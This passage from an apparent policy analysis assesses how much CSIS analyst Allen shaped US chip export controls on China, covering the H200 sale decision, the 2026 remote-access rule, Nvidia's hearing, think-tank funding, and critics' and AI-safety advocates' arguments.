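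The August approval went against both Allen and the members of Congress, so it shows little about CSIS in particular. The administration was also willing to trade export controls for concessions. In May 2025 it told makers of chip design software that they needed licences for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. Allen argued for the controls on the basis of how long they could delay China, but the negotiators also had to consider what China would offer for their removal.

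The H200 decision is the clearest case of the president acting against Allen's advice to Congress. Six days after Allen and the three other witnesses at a Senate hearing opposed selling the chip to China, Trump announced that he would allow it, though the hearing may have strengthened senators' opposition. In February the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that the H200 policy would help China build better AI models and that officials would find the licence terms hard to audit. Allen and the other witnesses had all made a similar case in December, so the institute could have reached this conclusion without CSIS.

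Matt Pottinger's testimony of January 2026 raises the same difficulty. Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued against selling advanced chips to China and compared the trade to selling submarines. The month before, Allen had asked senators to imagine a submarine sale. Allen's testimony was public, so Pottinger could have read it.

But Pottinger did not need to borrow the submarine comparison from Allen. He was already at the White House when the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its chip supplier, two years before Allen joined CSIS, and someone with his views could easily think of nuclear submarines as a technology that no country would sell to a rival. Showing that he borrowed it would require a citation, an acknowledgement, or an unusual detail that both versions share, such as Allen's prediction that China would take the submarines apart while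 continuing to fund its own shipyards. Even that proof would only establish that Allen had influenced another witness, not the H200 decision, which was already a month old.

### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that cannot import an AI chip may still rent one in someone else's data center and use it remotely. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the US government had held for nearly twenty years that providing cloud computing was not an export. Controls on shipping a chip therefore did not automatically apply to renting it out.

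CSIS scholars noticed early that iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company, was reaching Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* refers to the center's previous work on the company. The Review Commission's 2023 report cites the Australian Financial Review, not CSIS, for the story.

The Biden administration tried to restrict this access in January 2025, as part of a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew that system in May. Meanwhile, members of both parties had introduced the Remote Access Security Act. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* supported the aim of closing such gaps but warned that the bill could slow American innovation. The idea already had many supporters when Allen told senators in December 2025 that Chinese companies should not be able to rent American computing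 power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and the Senate version had two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

BIS filed its own rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

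The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Lutnick considered chips unusually likely to be diverted in these countries. Another provision gives manufacturers fewer ways to rebut BIS's presumption that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers are controlled AI chips. This addresses a problem Allen had described to the House, where he explained how Huawei used shell companies to order chips from TSMC. Allen did not uncover those orders himself, however, and American officials had told TSMC to halt some shipments to China in late 2024.

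The rule was a mixed success by Allen's standard of surprise. Washington had debated remote access for years, and companies with pending chip sales received 90 days to obtain licenses. But advance warning does less harm with remote access than it did with memory chips, because companies cannot stockpile rented computing time. They can move chips into a foreign data center early, but the rule also restricts whom that data center may serve.

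*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Allen had spent four years asking for a stronger BIS, but the administration had others draft this rule.

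The announcement credits no outside adviser. CSIS published Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) on November 18, two days after BIS filed the rule, so the paper could not have shaped the policy, though it could help companies understand it. Allen's advice came before the rule, but so did the House bill and the abandoned Biden rule, either of which would have given the drafters a more direct model than his testimony.

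Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before BIS acted, after reports about his personal conduct and his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. Megaspeed had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and investigators were examining whether some had reached China. The rule was 132 pages long, so work on it probably began before he resigned, but the scandal may have affected when the administration released it.

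### The Huang hearing

Nvidia had reinstated Huang by December 3, 2026, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, opened by listing three ways around the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access. Four years earlier, Allen had pointed out the danger the committee was now examining, smuggling through foreign data centers.

Scott did not mention Allen. In his opening statement, he referred to "troubling reports" and to concerns that senators of both parties had raised, but named neither CSIS nor any other think tank (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).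 His admission supports Allen's prediction that smuggling would be a problem, but it is not evidence that Allen's work led to the hearing. The Megaspeed affair is a much more obvious cause.

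## How industry, supporters of engagement and AI-safety advocates responded

Huang departed from Nvidia's earlier position in December 2026 when he admitted that smugglers were taking its technology into China. In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a defense of tighter chip controls that described such smuggling. Nvidia dismissed such stories as "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to Fortune.

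Like most of the public debate over export controls, this exchange was about the policy rather than CSIS. The Wire China called Allen "one of the most influential analysts in Washington" on the subject, but this was a compliment introducing an interview guest rather than an assessment. His most detailed critics were other CSIS scholars, who mostly argued against the controls without naming him.

### Nvidia and the "AI doomers"

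In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that the controls were "a failure". He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, while Chinese companies developed their own chips. The drop strongly suggests that the controls hurt Nvidia, but it is poor evidence that they failed, because the United States had banned Nvidia from selling China its best chips and its share would probably have fallen whether or not China made progress. A better test would compare the computing power Chinese developers have with what they would have had without the controls.

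That autumn the Senate considered a rule that would have made companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to Chinese ones. Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from selling these chips to China over the following year. It attributed the rule to "AI doomers", its name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored the rule, replied that nothing was more "America First" than keeping American chips from the country's enemies. Congress left the rule out of the final defense bill.

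Nvidia's label was not a rebuttal of Banks's argument, since a senator can want to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces without expecting AI to end humanity. BIS had justified the 2022 controls by citing China's military and surveillance, and Allen's case also rested mainly on competition with China. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that Huang returned to the theme in July 2026, urging policymakers to ignore "science fiction" fears about AI, which he thought could slow its adoption and weaken American competitiveness.

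Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, spoke with a wide range of people about opposing Nvidia and reported widespread fear among think-tank researchers who publish work against the company's interests. They had heard rumors of attempts to get critics fired and of hostile stories in the press. Adler had also heard that major AI companies privately disagreed with Nvidia but kept quiet because speaking out could damage their business.

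Adler wrote that he had no "smoking gun" and that the fear might or might not be justified. His report is therefore evidence of what researchers believe, not of retaliation by Nvidia. But even an unfounded fear could distort the debate if it stops experts from publishing.

### Chip companies among CSIS's donors

Allen kept arguing for controls while Nvidia gave money to his employer. CSIS names everyone who gives $5,000 or more, as CSIS's *Our Donors* explains, but it groups donors in bands and does not publish exact sums. An undated list, CSIS's *Corporations*, includes these chip companies and their trade association:

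| Contribution | Donors from the chip industry |
|---|---|
| $250,000 or more | Qualcomm |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | ASML, Samsung, SK Americas |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | Nvidia, Infineon, Semiconductor Industry Association |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all run large data centers, are on the same list. Governments with a stake in the controls also give money. According to CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government*, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each contributed at least $250,000.

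These lists do not show which program received the money or whether it affected anyone's conclusions. Nvidia's donation clearly did not buy Allen's support, since he recommended blocking sales worth billions of dollars to the company. Donors could still influence which subjects a think tank studies, which the lists would not show. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, lists both Nvidia and Anthropic as backers in *Our Supporters*, although the two companies want opposite policies.

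Funding for a particular study is more revealing. CSIS promises in its *Financial Information* to disclose such support on the publication itself. It disclosed that Applied Materials and Onto Innovation paid for a 2024 series on how export controls affect American companies. Both make chipmaking equipment, and neither is on the corporate donor list. The series concluded that Washington should limit further controls on such equipment when other countries do not impose them too. Companies may fund scholars who already agree with them, but a conclusion this convenient for the sponsors is a good reason to check the evidence.

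### The argument inside CSIS

CSIS scholars disagreed even about which exports to restrict. James Lewis, who directed the center's technology program and had helped negotiate an international agreement on export controls, wanted to let China buy chips but not the machines to make them. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, he wrote that controls on equipment, which Japan and the Netherlands had joined, set China back years, but that bans on the chips themselves only encouraged China to build its own industry.

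Lewis argued from earlier American controls on satellites. After China learned from launching American satellites, Washington blocked exports of satellites and their components. European companies then developed their own parts, and American suppliers permanently lost customers. Lewis also said that fears about AI chips reflected a misunderstanding of how AI works. Chinese developers, including the founder of DeepSeek, have since named the shortage of chips as a serious obstacle, which weakens that part of his argument.

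William Reinsch, Allen's co-author on the BIS budget study, was more worried about the equipment makers. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, which he wrote with Whitney and Schleich, described how Chinese companies could escape American controls. They could "design out" American technology by buying equivalent products from Chinese, Japanese or European suppliers, or "design around" it by inventing a method that makes the restricted product unnecessary.

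Their main example of designing around was advanced packaging, which connects several chips so closely that they work almost as one. A company that cannot make the most advanced chips may get similar performance by combining weaker ones. Packaging needs less precise machines than chipmaking, and China already did 38 percent of the world's conventional packaging, assembly and testing. The authors therefore thought broad American controls on packaging would mostly hurt American firms.

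In November 2024 Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich published a second report, on chipmaking equipment. It opens with the phrase "choke off" in quotation marks, apparently a reference to the title of Allen's 2022 report. They found American suppliers most exposed in equipment for depositing thin films on wafers, etching patterns into them, checking for defects and testing finished chips. Some foreign competitors used their freedom from American rules as a selling point. If Chinese factories stopped buying American machines, the United States would lose revenue for research, information about what China was buying, and the power to threaten further controls.

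Reinsch and colleagues did not want to abolish the controls. They considered ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines a good target because no other company makes them. For machines that China can buy elsewhere, they wanted allies to agree to the same restrictions. This principle is sound, and Allen had also asked for allied cooperation in 2022. It is harder to tell whether American controls caused the substitution that the series describes.

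Two of the paper's examples are weaker than they look. Whitney and colleagues call "Document 79", a secret Chinese plan to replace Western technology, the clearest evidence of the trend in Chinese policy. But they also say that Chinese leaders circulated it in the weeks before the October 2022 controls, so it cannot have been a response to them. The other example is a 232-layer memory chip that YMTC produced in 2022 with advanced packaging. Such a chip takes years to develop, so YMTC must have started before that October. Both could be reactions to earlier American measures against ZTE and Huawei.

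The strongest claim came from an employee of an American chip company, who told the researchers that the October 2022 controls "poured 'jet fuel'" on Chinese innovation. The employee had a commercial interest in looser rules but could also observe Chinese customers closely.

The same month, Allen published his own study of the equipment industry, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. It contains the examples of solar cells, Tesla and YMTC that he later gave the Senate, and is probably the earlier paper he adapted for that testimony. According to its financial data, Chinese revenue at the three largest American toolmakers grew faster than their revenue in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. ASML and the two leading Japanese suppliers also did better in China than elsewhere.

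Allen also collected figures on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, but growth slowed slightly after 2021. If the controls had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. But the data omit Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may be among the most important Chinese competitors, and Allen acknowledged that his figures could not prove his interpretation.

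The sales figures do not disprove Reinsch's argument either. Allen thought Chinese factories were buying early because they expected tighter controls, and in July 2024 the heads of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases. Stockpiling can hide a shift to Chinese suppliers for several years. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, a column by Reinsch, described the effect on revenue as small for American chipmakers and larger for toolmakers. Toolmakers also told CSIS that their Chinese sales would have grown much faster if customers had not been replacing them. The controls can therefore cost American companies money even while sales rise, but only the companies can estimate the loss, and they have a reason to overestimate it.

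Newer figures support the critics' case. Allen had put Chinese toolmakers' 2023 share of their home market at 9.6 percent, or 15 percent by another estimate. In March 2026, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell reported in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the share had risen from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. The share was 40 percent for etching and thin-film machines. They also cited a forecast that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026.

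If the estimates are comparable, Chinese toolmakers more than doubled their market share in two years. Part of the increase may have come from the end of stockpiling, because the Chinese share rises when factories buy fewer foreign machines, even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before. The gains were probably in equipment for older chips, as Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell acknowledge. They write that China beat an official target of 30 percent, but the Chinese plan that Allen quotes set that target for machines that make 14-to-20-nanometer chips, not for the whole market.

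The three also link a 9.8 percent fall in China's chip output in 2022 to the controls, which were in force for less than three months of that year. They are more convincing on how controls could help Chinese chipmakers. For decades the Chinese government had pressed companies that use chips to buy domestic ones, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. The risk of losing the best foreign chips gave those companies a commercial reason to buy Chinese ones.

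Wessner presented this view to a House subcommittee in April 2026, speaking for himself. In *Computing Power and Competition* (2026), he called export controls an important tool but said they could not be the "sole pillar" of American strategy. He asked for tax credits, research funding, a larger technical workforce and green cards for foreign science graduates.

He also told the House that Chinese companies could make chips "close to the leading edge". In a less alarming paper, he, Shivakumar and Howell wrote that equipment controls had so far effectively kept China from going beyond 7 nanometers. TSMC was already making 7-nanometer AI chips for Huawei in 2019.

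The same three authors, all colleagues of Allen, had written an earlier CSIS paper, *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. It cited his 2022 report to explain what the controls were for, but called them "at best a short-term palliative".

### Critics outside CSIS and reactions in China

Supporters of engagement outside CSIS made similar arguments. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo questioned whether Washington had kept its promise to put strict controls on only a few technologies. He saw the controls spreading to large parts of the chip and computing industries. Triolo has long studied Chinese technology policy, but he also works for DGA-Albright Stonebridge, a consulting firm whose corporate clients may gain from looser rules.

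Estimates of the cost to American companies depend on the policy they assume. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* cites a business group's estimate of $83 billion in lost sales a year and 124,000 lost jobs, which assumes American companies lose the Chinese market completely. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) also models a full separation, and acknowledges that the actual controls are much narrower. Huawei's decision to replace Qualcomm's chips in one of its phones is a more concrete case. The Stimson Center's article says Qualcomm lost sales of 60 million chipsets in 2024 as a result.

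One outside critic, Imran Khalid, did name CSIS. *The Chip War With China Is Failing*, his June 2026 article in Foreign Policy in Focus, cited a CSIS assessment as evidence that China had responded in the same way to every new restriction. Khalid conceded that the controls had delayed China's access to the most advanced manufacturing by several years. His article gives little indication that CSIS's best-known work on the subject supported the controls.

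Supporters of the controls replied that China wanted self-reliance anyway. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that Xi Jinping was demanding it before the chip controls. Allen made the same point, citing Chinese plans from 2006 and 2015. This evidence shows that the controls did not create China's ambition, but it does not address the critics' claim that the controls sped up China's efforts.

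Allen's phrase about "strangling" Chinese industry "with an intent to kill" was not unusually violent for its time. Journalists had called American controls a "lethal blow" and written that they left Huawei "kneecapped", according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). The usual Chinese term for the technological chokepoints that state media listed in 2018 translates roughly as "neck-gripping" technologies, so a Chinese complaint about strangulation does not show that its author had read Allen.

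Chinese experts mostly responded to US government actions. For example, Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* recounts that the trade scholar Cui Fan wrote a long analysis after Washington expanded its controls on September 29, 2025. He wrote about American policy and China's retaliation, not Allen's report.

After the Trump administration approved the H200 chip for sale to China, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned a cap on imports. This was awkward for supporters of engagement, because selling to China can keep its companies dependent only if they are allowed to buy. In November 2026, Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*.

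### AI-safety advocates

AI-safety advocates disagree about chip controls, and they have apparently not examined how much CSIS influenced the controls. Their most direct connection with Allen is the December 2025 Senate hearing, where a witness from Anthropic joined him in opposing H200 sales. In defending the controls in 2025, Anthropic had made an argument mainly about national advantage, that American leadership in AI depended on having more computing power than China.

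Safety advocates have further reasons to support limits. Powerful AI models need large numbers of chips, which governments can count and track much more easily than ideas or software. If fewer countries can train such models, fewer have to agree to a slowdown. A lead over China could also give American companies time to test a dangerous model without being overtaken. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter is popular among safety advocates, opposed selling China either the H20 or the H200. He has also criticised AI companies for using China as an excuse to avoid regulation at home.

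The weak point in this case is that export controls do not require American companies to use their lead for safety work, and the companies may use it to build more powerful models sooner. The problem becomes more serious if AI systems can help design their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, published on December 2, 2026, treats that possibility as central to the current debate over controls. If AI speeds up its own development, a small advantage in computing power could grow quickly. That would strengthen the case for restricting chips, but it would also make both countries more afraid to pause.

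Other researchers think the language of a race is itself dangerous. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could increase the risk of conflict. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the evidence that China was racing the United States to build superintelligence. The 2018 paper appeared before Allen joined CSIS, but the objection applies to some of what he wrote there. For example, he told the Senate that denying China chips was the most significant American move in "the AI race".

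Allen was open to talking to China, and had taken part in the Pentagon's attempt to discuss military AI with Chinese officers in 2021. He also wanted new controls to come as a surprise. Surprise prevents stockpiling, but it gives Chinese officials less reason to trust American assurances. Any agreement to limit dangerous AI would depend partly on that trust.
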